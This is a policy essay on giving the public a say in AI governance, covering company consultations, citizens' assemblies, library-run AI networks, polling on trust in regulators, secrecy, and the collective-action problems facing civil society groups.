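AI companies have experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles for an AI model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. A model Anthropic trained on these principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own. Yet a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and Claude itself but no public input. Landemore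 concludes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic has proof that public input can work but lacks the will to use it. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

In 2022 Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries on harassment in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, call Meta's and Anthropic's efforts promising first steps, and think democratic processes are most valuable for decisions that affect all of society. In all these cases, however, the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answer.

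The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests ways to give the public more power inside a company. A council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on the board, though other board members could outvote it. Alternatively, an outside organisation could hold a "golden share" that let it veto specific violations of the company's mission. Either would need protection from the company that created it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, had funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. Yet, as Stanger points out, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech in January 2025 without consulting it.

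### Reforming the process or building an alternative

Austin wants AI governance to be, at a minimum, representative, transparent and accountable. She objects to the private meetings, and also argues that officials have replaced the public's preferences with their own and that nobody elected Altman to decide which harms the world should accept. She asks the companies to honour their stated commitment to democratic governance.

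Austin is especially critical of the White House accord. It appears to approve the companies' meetings on safety standards, but the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman soon joined Trump's Super Intelligence Force, was already investigating several of the signatories. She argues that the administration can now approve cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute cooperation it doesn't, including a slowdown. No legislature chose this arrangement, and the companies can't predict how it will be applied.

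Her three requirements favour different bodies. A randomly chosen assembly is more representative than a legislature, but voters can't remove its members as they can legislators. Companies, however, can lobby legislators and help elect them. A campaign group can publish everything it does and still represent only its supporters. A government would probably have to combine different bodies to satisfy all three requirements, perhaps with an assembly that makes recommendations in public and elected officials who must accept them or explain why not.

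In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanger doubts that institutions built by AI companies can control those companies. She argues that civil society should found and govern an alternative. She wouldn't give the job to universities, because many depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. She would start with public libraries. Each could run a small AI system for its community, trained on local records, with limited computing power and a fixed term that its board would have to renew. Users could take their history to another provider, and they would have to prove their identity to use the most dangerous capabilities.

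Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each, and that philanthropy could pay for it. She estimates that the full network would need $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, which would depend on federal money. A library network could give people a real alternative for everyday use, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model, so her plan complements a public regulator more than it replaces one.

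### Whom people trust

Polls show wide support for controls on AI but no clear favourite to run them. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, the median share who did was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

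A six-country survey in 2025 also found that citizens did not favour deregulation (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025, *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*). In a 2026 poll that Austin cites, 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. If the pollster asked about both in one question, some people may have said yes mainly because they didn't want a data centre nearby.

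Election results are also hard to interpret. Merve Hickok and Rotenberg write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that more than half of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But someone who voted for a Democrat because of electricity prices may have no opinion on how to test a frontier model. The change of mind in Taiwan is another reason for caution, since polls record what people think before anyone has explained the drawbacks.

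### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Citizens can learn enough to choose between options that experts have prepared, even if most can't judge a technical test of a frontier model. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would select three constitutions for AI models from drafts by companies, researchers and the public, and companies seeking certain federal contracts would have to use one of the three. CAISI would analyse the drafts and advise the council when new capabilities required changes.

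The weak point of Frazier's proposal is that experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing materials, so the companies could influence which risks the members hear about. Letting critics of the industry add their own material would help. Values and technical facts are also hard to separate. When members in Snohomish County debated whether the cutoff for no longer using an AI system should be an error rate of 15% or 5%, they were deciding how much risk to accept. But the right figure depends on whether an error means a misspelt name or a missed heart attack, and on how often people make the same mistake.

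An assembly that meets over three weekends is too slow for individual decisions such as whether to suspend a model that night, but it can decide beforehand what would justify a suspension, who may order one and how soon they must publish their reasons. For larger questions, Landemore proposes working at three speeds. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. People would then correct it in online discussions, followed by national assemblies and finally a global one.

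The fastest stage of Landemore's plan depends on the companies whose power is in question, because they would run the consultation and their models would summarise the answers. She acknowledges the danger, citing an Economist investigation that found leading models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Publishing the original answers, with names removed, would let independent researchers check the summaries.

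Governments have reasons to keep some information secret, such as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. But they often give companies information that they withhold from everyone else. In August 2026 the Trump administration privately gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others its framework for early access to models and does not plan to publish it, according to Stanger. A public-interest group could read such documents under the same confidentiality rules as the companies.

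The US Senate held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, which gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy for Congress's failure to pass several AI bills, arguing that the public never learned enough to press for them. But they had objected to the forums at the time, and Chuck Schumer, who organised the forums, instead blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg's comparison with the 9/11 Commission is more persuasive, because the commission held public hearings even though it was investigating a national security disaster.

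### Front groups and the problem of staying power

A company can also fund a group that speaks in the public's name, as tobacco companies have done. Governments can require groups to disclose their donors and refuse the public-interest seat to any that depend on the industry. Some cases would still be hard to judge, since a group with one industry grant may be quite independent. A randomly chosen assembly is harder to fake because no company can pick the members, although it may pay for the event or supply the speakers. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* also describes "participation-washing", in which institutions invite criticism but keep complete control over the outcome.

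Even honest civil society groups struggle to last. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why a few companies with a lot at stake can defeat millions of people who each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and save 340 million Americans $10 each. The public would gain $3.4 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, even if the other four did nothing. No individual would spend more than $10 supporting it, and most would spend nothing, because one person's contribution wouldn't decide whether the rule passes.

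Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, expects this to happen after the midterms. Public anger helped elect a Democratic Congress, but she warns that the industry has often won over legislators with money, access and predictions that regulation will damage the economy. Voters may have stopped paying attention by the time a committee settles the details of a bill.

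Citizens' groups can still win despite the obstacles Olson describes, because people also join campaigns out of conviction. Anti-tobacco groups, for example, have lasted for decades. Governments can improve the odds by funding a permanent advocate. A group with a budget of $5 million a year would cost each American less than two cents annually, and a legal right to information would reduce some of its research expenses. Inexpensive research also helps. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the regulatory proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its underlying documentation is published for anyone to use.

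The Snohomish assembly wanted an oversight board partly because new problems would arise after the assembly ended. Belgium already has a permanent citizens' council. If such a council regularly drew new members by lot, a company would have to win over each new group, although it could still build relationships with the permanent staff who brief them.
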